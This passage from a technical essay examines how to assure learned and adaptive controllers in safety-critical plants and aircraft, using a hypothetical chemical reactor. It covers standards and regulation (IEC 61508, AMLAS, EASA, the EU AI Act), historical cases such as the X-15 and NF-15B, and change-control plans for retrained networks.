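There is a good argument that IEC 62443 needs no special treatment of AI. A trained network is a file, the training computers are a development environment, and a new version of the network is a software update. The standard already requires control over who can change these and sets requirements for how suppliers develop their products. The joint guidance partly supports this view, since it tells owners to integrate AI like any other new system and states that access control, auditing and encryption still apply.

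The first gap is poisoned data. Suppose the designers retrain the reactor's network on 10,000 recorded batches, of which 150 used concentrated feed. If 100 of those 150 records are false, only 1% of the data are bad, but they make up two thirds of the network's examples of concentrated feed. Access controls stop an intruder from altering the records on the training computer, but they don't help if the false values came from a sensor manipulated months earlier, because the records are then exactly as the plant stored them. Supplier testing might catch the resulting behaviour, but only if someone tests concentrated feed thoroughly and knows what the valve should do.

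Manipulated sensors are a problem for conventional controllers as well. If a sensor reports 142 °C when the vessel is at 150 °C, the reading passes ordinary input checks because it is in the right format and within the normal range. A signature does not help if someone has tampered with the probe, since the sensor then signs a false value. Engineers can calculate how a conventional controller's fixed formula responds to a false reading, while the network may respond to a small change in input with a large and unexpected change in output.

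Existing practice therefore protects the routes that data and models travel, but engineers also have to check whether the data are true and whether the trained network behaves safely. Provenance records, residual detectors and limits on the network's commands can be part of a 62443 design, but an owner could apply the standard's access controls carefully and still omit these measures. CISA and its partners note that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, so plant owners have to specify many of these checks themselves.

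## What evidence do standards and regulators ask for?

The reactor's designers now have a hazard analysis, simulation results, failure records for the trip and a security plan. Someone outside the design team, such as a regulator, an insurer or a hired assessor, has to decide whether this is enough to let the reactor run. The designers can argue that the system is safe and attach evidence to each step of the argument, or they can show that they carried out every activity listed in a standard. Both approaches are harder to apply to learned controllers.

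### An assurance case for the reactor

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument explains why a claim follows from smaller claims, and evidence, such as a test result, supports the smallest claims directly. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not support. British law has required such cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

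The main claim for the reactor might be that the learned controller causes at most one burst vessel in 200,000 years. The argument is that the vessel bursts only if the controller causes a dangerous rise in temperature, the trip fails and the relief valve fails. The designers therefore need these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The controller causes at most one dangerous rise in 10 years | 263,000 simulated batches without one | The simulator behaves like the plant |
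| The trip fails on at most 5 in 1,000 demands | Failure records for this type of thermostat, and yearly tests | The yearly test finds every hidden failure |
| The relief valve fails on at most 1 in 100 demands | Maintenance records | The valve is large enough for the fastest runaway |
| The three fail independently | Drawings that show separate sensors, wiring and power supplies | Nobody disables two of them on purpose |
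| The controller never runs on water above 20 °C | Tests of the interlock that blocks a batch above 18 °C | The water warms by less than 2 °C during a batch |

Multiplying the three rates gives the figure in the main claim, as in the earlier calculation. The layout makes it easy for an assessor to see which claims need scrutiny. The claim about the controller has by far the weakest support, so an assessor would naturally ask which water temperatures the simulated batches covered.

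### Claims about data and training

A claim about a trained network depends on how its makers chose the data and ran the training. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for building this part of the case, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument, for which AMLAS supplies a pattern with blanks to fill in:

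1. Scope: the engineers take the hazard analysis as given and state which safety requirement depends on the network.
2. Requirements: they turn it into something measurable. For the reactor, this might be that the network keeps the vessel below 145 °C with water between 5 and 20 °C, even if the thermometer is wrong by 1 °C.
3. Data: they derive what the data must contain to meet that requirement.
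4. Learning: they justify the type of network and the training method, and show that the result meets the requirement on test data.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers check the network on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: the engineers show that the network still meets the requirement when it is connected to the real valve and thermometer, and that a monitor detects when the plant departs from what they assumed.

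The data stage covers four properties of the data. For the reactor, relevant data come from this vessel and this feed, and complete data cover the full 5 to 20 °C range. Accurate data match a calibrated thermometer's readings, and balanced data include enough batches with concentrated feed, even if such batches are rare in production. The verification data have to stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the network until it passed on those particular batches.

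This would have helped before the August accident. If the operating domain had included water at 28 °C, nobody could honestly have signed a claim that data with water only at 15 °C were complete. But AMLAS does not identify conditions that nobody listed, such as scale in the cooling jacket, and it leaves the developers to justify how many batches are enough. It is also best suited to networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. The reactor's network learned by trial and error, so its commands during training determined which temperatures it encountered. A claim that its training data were complete therefore has to cover the states it reached as well as the conditions at the start of each batch.

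### A case written to persuade

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the case had treated it as paperwork and had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years.

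Leveson sees this as a weakness of the method. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). She would rather have engineers try to show that their system is unsafe, as hazard analysis does. The reactor's table has the same fault, since every entry under "Evidence" supports its claim.

Critics also object that nobody can say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose the designers are 95% sure of each of the five claims. They can be 95% sure of all five together if the doubts coincide, but only 75% sure if the doubts never overlap, and the case does not show which is closer to the truth. Researchers have proposed formulas for combining such figures. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen of these proposals in 2017 and found examples where each gave an implausible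 answer.

One reply to both objections is to write the doubts into the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false, a piece of evidence misleading or a step in the argument invalid. In a method called Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developers record defeaters and then refute each one, change the design, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. For the reactor, a reviewer might write:

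- The simulator has never reproduced a real batch with water above 17 °C. (The designers run 20 such batches under the fixed formula and compare the temperatures.)
- The same technician sets the trip and calibrates the controller's thermometer. (A second technician takes over one of the jobs.)
- Scale in the jacket weakens the cooling while the water is cold. (Nobody has an answer yet.)

The unanswered doubt is the most useful line in the case, because the designers learn from it that they must measure the scale or add a limit on it to the operating domain. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have suggested measuring confidence by the number of doubts eliminated, for example nine out of ten. This makes progress easy to see, but the tenth doubt may matter more than the other nine, and a team can improve its score by listing trivial doubts. Defeaters reduce confirmation bias only if someone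 with a reason to find problems writes them, and they don't cover problems that no reviewer thinks of.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

The older standards rely less on argument. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to trace each detailed software requirement to the code and its tests, and to trace the code and tests back to the requirements, so that an assessor can find code that no requirement calls for. IEC 61508 grades methods of specification, design and testing by the safety integrity level that the software must support.

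The reactor's network runs on a few dozen lines of code that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Each line traces to a requirement to run the network, but the weights determine the valve's position, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.31 rather than 0.13. Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, also loses its value, because testers could reach almost complete coverage with a single temperature reading.

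According to ISO/IEC, if a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs, engineers can still get a transparent model and show that it complies. But developers often choose AI because no such relationship is available, and compliance is then hard to demonstrate.

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, hardly mentions AI. Its software part lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among design techniques and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers programs that use AI to correct faults, so it neither bans neural networks inside a safety function nor gives guidance on using them. ISO/IEC note that some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

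### Three uses of AI, and three classes

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024, was an attempt to fill this gap. It covers three uses of AI. In the first, AI is part of a safety function, such as a network that decides when to trip the reactor. In the second, a network controls the reactor and a conventional trip protects it. In the third, engineers use AI to design the trip. The invented reactor is an example of the second, so it needs the least new evidence about AI.

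The report also sorts AI technology into classes according to whether engineers know how to provide the evidence. The reactor examples here are hypothetical:

| Class | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are sufficient | The two-neuron network from the proof example, which an engineer can check by hand |
| II | Existing standards are insufficient, but known additional methods can supply the missing evidence | A trained network, frozen and verified for a narrow operating domain |
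| III | No known set of methods supplies enough evidence | A large network that keeps learning in service |

A network's class depends on the available methods as well as the technology, so a better verifier could move it from class III to class II. For class II, engineers choose the properties that matter, such as robustness, at three stages: collecting data, deriving a model from it, and running the model. They then select methods and acceptance criteria for each property. This is a sensible way to plan the work, but two teams could disagree about whether the known methods are enough for the same network, and assigning it a class would not resolve their disagreement.

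TR 5469 is limited to protective functions. In the IEC 61508 approach, designers should first make a plant inherently safer, then add protective devices, and finally give users information about the remaining risks. The report offers no method for AI in the first or last step. For example, it would not cover an AI program's proposal for a cooler reaction that could not run away.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in several parts. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

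The next edition of IEC 61508 depends on that work. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of a draft of the standard's first part. The draft applied to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the extra requirements of TS 22440. For class III, it included only a note that a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A processor could therefore have a SIL 3 rating while the class III software running on it had none.

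The third edition was nearly finished by late 2026. The catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) shows that voting closed on 13 November, with the edition still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The catalogue entry lists a clarification on AI among the changes but refers readers to other documents for further guidance. The new software part keeps its traceability requirements and moves them into a single table, so the mismatch with trained weights remains. If the new edition appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II software to an unfinished supplement.

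### Road vehicles and aircraft

Carmakers have had a more specific document since December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, to AI systems. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related part, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It also covers assurance arguments, including the balance between numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and requires developers to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use. Re-evaluation matters on public roads because the evidence can go out of date even if the software does not change.

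For aviation, the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to supply the development process that DO-178C lacks. The process starts with a stated operating domain and data requirements, and ends with a trained model that engineers implement in ordinary software or hardware. The draft concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service. A manufacturer can rely on such a standard for certification only if the regulator accepts it.

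The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its own framework. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from the British regulator CAA, lists the framework's four building blocks as a trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and measures against the remaining risk. Learning assurance is the counterpart of tracing code to requirements. Developers have to show how they selected and labelled the data, why the data represent the operating domain, and that the model performs well on new inputs and under disturbances.

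EASA also grades systems by the role left to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) warned that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. EASA also wrote that an AI tool may need no qualification if people or other programs fully and independently verify its output. A language model that drafts rules for a controller could be exempt on this basis, but only if the check would catch every dangerous rule.

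In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised machine learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised machine learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. The proposal would therefore not cover a controller like the reactor's, which learned by reinforcement, if one were used in an aircraft. It also would not cover a supervisor with seven written rules, although programs for checking rule bases have existed since the 1980s.

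EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, a separate guidance document, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes rule-based systems) and Level 3. The specifications in NPA 2025-07 do not yet cover these, but developers of such controllers can see from the paper what evidence EASA is considering.

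### European law after July 2026

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the design, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure, but the Act sets no failure rate. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment.

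Under the amendment, an AI system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience is also no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The reactor's network probably still counts as one, even if its makers say that it only increases the yield, because a wrong valve command can burst the vessel. The makers might reply that the trip would prevent the accident, and the text does not settle whether to take a separate protection into account. Under the product rules, a safety component is high-risk only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

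For systems built without training, such as expert systems, the Act's data-quality criteria apply only to test data. This is reasonable up to a point, but a wrong rule can be as dangerous as a wrong training example.

Machinery now follows a different route because the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says that the European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers who comply with the official standards under the AI Act are presumed to meet the machinery requirements for such systems. In principle, they need no separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

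From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess any component that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A trip that keeps learning in service clearly falls under this rule. It is less clear whether a network frozen after training counts as self-evolving, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask the assessment body before designing one.

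Aircraft remain under aviation law. Under the AI Act, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and the July amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. EASA responded to those requirements with NPA 2025-07.

### Who has to comply?

Few of these documents bind anyone on their own:

| Document | Who has to follow it |
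|---|---|
| AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Companies whose products or systems they cover, from the dates given |
| NPA 2025-07 | Nobody yet, because it is a proposal |
| EASA's concept papers | Nobody, unless EASA applies them to a particular project |
| IEC 61508, DO-178C, ISO/PAS 8800, ARP6983/ED-324 | Companies whose regulator, customer or contract requires them |
| TR 5469 and AMLAS | Nobody, because they only give guidance |

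EASA can make its guidance binding through a special condition, an additional requirement for a product that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover. EASA says it has already used its first two concept papers this way in certification projects. A product in such a project is not yet approved, however, and EASA's September 2026 paper lists its roadmap, proposals and research but no approved system.

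Conventional software and protective equipment, by contrast, have a long record of approvals under DO-178C and IEC 61508. The reactor's owner can therefore ask an assessor to approve the trip and to treat the network as an ordinary control system. The process industry's limit on reliability claims for such systems would then apply to the network. The approval would cover only the trip's ability to stop the reactor, and the owner would still need evidence that the network fails no more often than the assessor assumed.

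## Where do dependability requirements conflict with flexibility?

An assessor approves a controller as it is on a given day, but many owners choose intelligent control because it can keep adjusting afterwards or handle conditions nobody specified in advance. Ken Frith's question of how to assure a system that keeps changing itself was already old in 2000. Control engineers had been struggling with it long before neural networks were practical, and some of their early answers were discouraging.

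### How an adaptive controller adjusts its gains

A gain is the number by which a controller multiplies a measurement to compute its command. In one common type of adaptive control, a reference model computes how the plant ought to respond, and the controller changes its gains until the plant responds that way. If r is the target and y the measured output, the command is

u = k r − K y,

and the gains change according to

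dK/dt = γ y e and dk/dt = −γ r e,

where e is the measured output minus the reference model's output, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. When y is positive and higher than it should be, K rises and the controller pushes back harder.

By 1980 researchers had proved several such rules stable, but the proofs assumed that the designers knew the basic structure of the plant, including how directly a command affects the output. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that real plants always have fast behaviour that the model omits, such as the lag in a valve or the bending of a wing.

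In their main example, the designers believe that the plant is 2/(s + 1), in the usual notation for linear systems. With that plant, every positive K is stable. The true plant also has a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). With K held constant, its behaviour depends on the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0,

and a standard test shows that it is stable only if 229 + 458K is less than 31 × 259, which means K below about 17. The simulations started at K = 0.65, apparently a long way from trouble.

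In one of them, the target was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 acted on the output. The reference model's output is then also zero, so e equals y and the rule becomes dK/dt = γy². Since y² is never negative, K can only rise. The output stayed at a steady error for a long time while K slowly increased, until the loop became unstable.

Smaller disturbances only delay instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. If a disturbance makes the plant unstable in one hour, one a tenth of the size takes 100 hours, so a two-day acceptance test would miss the problem.

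They also found that the system in their example became unstable faster when the target oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second. At that frequency, the output lags half a cycle behind the command, so each correction reinforces the error. A slightly larger oscillation at half the frequency did not make the system unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. Their paper had provoked years of discussion by the time they published a journal version in 1985. The journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

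Later designs use remedies such as a dead zone, which stops adaptation when the error is small, and a leakage term, which keeps pulling the gains back towards their starting values. Engineers can also slow the adaptation. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a condition under which slow adaptation is stable.

Another remedy is to put a hard limit on the gains, such as K = 10 in the example. The plant is stable at every constant K up to 10, but as the fuzzy controller showed earlier, a plant can become unstable when its controller moves between settings that are each stable. The designers therefore also need a proof that the plant stays stable while K changes within the limit. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues give such a proof in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear plants whose full state the controller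 can measure. The designers still have to know enough about the omitted dynamics to choose 10 instead of 20.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket aircraft that made 199 research flights between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had little effect in the thin air at the top of a flight and a large effect lower down, so no single gain suited both. The pilot selected the gains in two of the three aircraft. The third had an adaptive system, the MH-96, which raised its gain until the control surfaces just began to oscillate and lowered it when the oscillation grew. The MH-96 was therefore designed to work close to the limit of stability.

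On 15 November 1967 an X-15 research aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to a wing-tip experiment that management had not required anyone to test under flight conditions. One minute after launch, electrical arcing in the experiment's motor began to disturb the aircraft's systems, and it continued to do so for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and later the loss of two dampers, while the flight controller on the ground kept telling him that he was on course.

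The aircraft slowly turned sideways to its direction of flight. Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the thrusters with a separate stick, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams reported a spin, and about half a minute later the aircraft came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

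Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96's tendency to oscillate at or near its maximum gain was already known. They think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the system. But they do not treat adaptation as the root cause of the accident, since the arcing started it and the ground team could have ended the mission early. The MH-96 made the emergency worse when the pilot was too busy to remember to switch it off.

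Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only fatal flight accident on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is only slightly reassuring, because few crewed vehicles have had such a system. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation of the original controller and designed a provably correct alternative. A better controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but not the arcing that came before it. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive control chosen for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15.

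### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight. A conventional control law computed the commands, and the networks added corrections whenever the aircraft didn't respond as a reference model predicted. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. When the pilot then pulled the stick back, the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

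Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Without a failure, both gave a 2. With the failure, their ratings were:

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from normal | A | 3 | 2 |
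| 2° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from normal | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from normal | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

In one case the networks reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish. But pilot B twice experienced a rolling oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement in the ratings.

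They traced the oscillation mainly to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch axis. This weight reduced unwanted pitching but also made the aircraft respond strangely in roll. Increasing a second weight would have corrected this, but the designers had set dead zones 20% wider than the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The errors during the oscillation fell within the dead zones, so the second weight did not increase. The dead zones were meant to guard against one danger of adaptation, but they stopped the networks from correcting a problem that the networks had created. Narrower dead zones would have allowed the correction but might have made the networks too sensitive.

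The benefit of the networks' learning is hard to judge because the pilots also adapted. Pilot A rated the frozen stabilator 5 at first and 3 on a later date, without help from the networks. The first session ended before pilot A could try the same failure with learning switched on. That missing test was probably the most relevant, because a pilot in a real emergency has no practice with the damage.

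### How NASA limited the network's authority

The networks ran on a single processor with no backup. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) identifies the worst case as a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that pushes a control surface to its limit. The flight computers therefore monitored quantities such as angle of attack and acceleration, and returned to the conventional control law if any left its permitted range.

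That was not enough in one simulated hardover, where the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. As with the reactor at 147 °C, the switch came too late to keep the aircraft within limits.

The engineers added a floating limiter, a window that follows each of the network's commands at a limited speed. The command can change at any speed inside the window. If it keeps moving in one direction and reaches the edge, the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional law takes over. In simulated hardovers, the limiter reduced the peak acceleration from 8.5–11 g to about 2.5 g.

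In return, pilots had to accept a slower pull on the stick. In simulation, the limiter also occasionally disengaged the network almost at once, typically with the largest failures, when an aircraft most needs the network's help. A large correction for severe damage can look much like a hardover at first. The engineers reduced the problem by giving the window different speeds before, during and after a failure, but they could do this only because they inserted the failures themselves and knew which kind to expect.

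### Learning inside a region already shown safe

The F-15's networks reacted to errors as they occurred. A controller can also search for improvements by deliberately trying commands whose results are still uncertain. In safe exploration, it tries only commands that it predicts will be safe, even under a pessimistic interpretation of the evidence so far.

Suppose the reactor's controller is searching for the highest safe target temperature. With a target of 140 °C, the measured peak was 143 °C. The engineers allow 1 °C for measurement error and assume that each extra degree of target raises the peak by at most 1.5 °C. The true peak was therefore at most 144 °C, and the controller may raise the target by up to (150 − 144)/1.5 = 4 °C.

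If the peak in fact rises by 1 °C for each degree added to the target, the next batch peaks at 147 °C. The same calculation then allows a target of 145.3 °C, then 145.8 °C, and so on towards 146 °C. This caution keeps the target about one degree below 147 °C, at which the peak would just reach the limit.

The guarantee depends on the assumed 1.5 °C, and reactions often speed up sharply near a runaway. If each degree of target above 142 °C raised the peak by 3 °C, the first step, to 144 °C, would take the reactor to 151 °C. The method also cannot find a better setting beyond a dangerous one. A region the controller explored in January may not be safe in August.

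In practice the assumption is usually statistical. A model predicts the result of each untried setting and a margin of uncertainty, and the controller excludes any setting whose margin crosses the limit. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used this method in 2016 to tune a real quadrotor drone's controller, starting from settings that worked but performed poorly. A wrong assumption does relatively little damage on a small drone. Controllers trained on recorded data, like the one in the 2,000-hour data-centre trial, do not need to experiment on the plant.

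### What survives an update?

Engineers retrain most learned controllers elsewhere and install a new version, rather than letting them learn in service. This avoids the instabilities described above, but engineers still need evidence that each new version is dependable. Bensalem and colleagues list this cycle of continuous improvement among the reasons that learned components are hard to engineer for safety.

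For the reactor, retraining affects each piece of evidence differently:

| Evidence | After the network is retrained |
|---|---|
| Failure records for the trip and relief valve | Still valid |
| Hazard analysis | Still valid if the network has the same task and operating domain |
| 263,000 simulated batches | Repeat, which takes about three days |
| Proof about the closed loop | Repeat, and it may fail |
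| Years of operation without needing the trip | Start again from zero |

The last row matters most for owners who update often. By the earlier formula for tests without failures, a month of operation without a dangerous failure supports a claim of at most one dangerous failure every ten days or so. An owner who installs a new version every month can't support a stronger claim from any one version's operation. The owner can argue that successive versions are similar, but a small change in the training data can greatly change the commands in some rare condition.

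Freezing the network keeps all this evidence valid as long as the plant and its surroundings stay the same. Seeking approval for each new version keeps the evidence current but delays every update. If an assessment takes three months, a network retrained for warm water in June is not approved until September. Either policy can delay a correction that everyone agrees is needed.

### Changes agreed in advance

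A third approach is to approve a procedure for change along with the first version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this a predetermined change control plan, and issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

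A plan for the reactor might allow engineers to retrain the network on new batches from the same vessel, but not to give it new inputs or use it with water above 20 °C. Each version would have to complete 263,000 simulated batches without a dangerous failure, pass a fixed set of difficult cases, and then run for a week in shadow mode. Engineers would also have to keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

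Such a plan needs a limit on the number of attempts. A network that only just misses the required failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing the simulated test by luck. If engineers retrain it 20 times and every version falls just as short, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The plan should require engineers to record every failed attempt and make the test stricter as the attempts add up.

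The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the original assessment do not count as substantial.

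The Machinery Regulation separately defines a substantial modification as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a plant owner who retrains a controller could become responsible for its conformity. Self-evolving safety functions need the outside assessment described earlier. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

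These rules specify who must approve a change, but they don't ensure that the agreed tests can detect a bad version. If a plan's tests are weak, a manufacturer could legally install a series of dangerous versions.

### What restrictions cost

A frozen controller also performs less well, because designers keep it away from limits that it could often approach safely. In the first example of reactor settings, yield rose from 60 to 75 as the peak temperature rose from 130 to 148 °C, or about 0.83 points per degree. Suppose the designers leave 2 °C for thermometer error, 3 °C for the valve's delay and 2.5 °C for errors in the model. The total margin of 7.5 °C would lower the yield by about 6 points, or 8% of its value at the warm setting.

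Adding the margins assumes that all three problems reach their worst at the same time. If they were independent random errors with similar distributions, engineers could combine them as the square root of the sum of squares, which gives a margin of 4.4 °C and a loss of about 5%. They should be cautious about using this smaller margin, because one hot, busy week can foul the thermometer and weaken the cooling at the same time.

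A narrow operating domain can reduce production more than any margin does, but much of that loss comes from having no good fallback. If the water is too warm for the network to control the reactor on 60 days a year, shutting down on those days loses 16% of annual production. Running the reactor with a fixed formula instead, at a 20% lower yield, loses only about 3%.

Measured losses in performance vary just as widely. In Tetteh and Fleming's simulations, an algorithm that met its average limit on a navigation task barely did the task, while Google's cooling system still saved considerable energy within a narrow operating range. A restriction reduces performance only slightly when the best behaviour is already well inside the limits, but it does so greatly when the task has many hazards or the reward is highest at the edge of the limits.

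### When a fixed controller is the greater risk

Adaptation carries risks, but it can help a system survive damage as well as perform better. A fixed controller depends on the plant staying as it was, and plants wear out and break. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a second test on the F-15, in which engineers simulated damage that made the aircraft itself less stable. Engaging the networks improved its stability. A later, redesigned controller also handled the frozen surfaces better than the first.

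An adaptive flight controller makes flying safer overall only if it prevents more losses than it causes. Suppose that damage a fixed controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and that adaptation saves half of those aircraft. Adaptation then prevents 5 × 10⁻⁸ losses per flight hour, so it must cause fewer than that on undamaged aircraft. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 60 million flight hours without an accident.

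The requirement becomes much easier to meet if adaptation stays off until a monitor detects damage. If the monitor engages it by mistake for 0.1% of flight time, the adaptive system does more harm than good only if it causes more than one loss per 20,000 hours of mistaken engagement. Demonstrating that it stays within that limit takes 60,000 hours. The monitor must also detect real damage reliably, or the benefit disappears.

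Adaptation is therefore easiest to justify in an aircraft or another system that cannot stop, when sudden damage would otherwise probably destroy it before anyone could retune the controller. It is hardest to justify where the plant has a safe state and changes slowly. The earlier barrier certificate tolerates losing just under one sixth of the reactor's original cooling, so if scale removes 1% of the original cooling each month, the certificate remains valid for about 16 months. Cleaning the jacket once a year keeps the fixed controller safe without any learning. When engineers can list the possible changes beforehand, such as a stuck valve or a weak pump, they can also verify a controller for each and switch between them, provided they verify the switching too.

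For changes that are slow but hard to predict, the reactor could adapt automatically only by increasing its minimum cooling. A program would estimate the cooling power b from the heat balance and pass it to the safety filter. If the estimate fell from 4 to 3 °C a minute, the filter would immediately raise its minimum valve opening at 145 °C from 0.25 to 0.33. If the estimate rose, an engineer would have to approve the change before the filter allowed less cooling. A faulty flow meter could then reduce production but not weaken the protection against overheating. Too much cooling is also unsafe because it lets unreacted material build up, so the designers would need to limit how far the program can raise the minimum opening without an engineer's approval.
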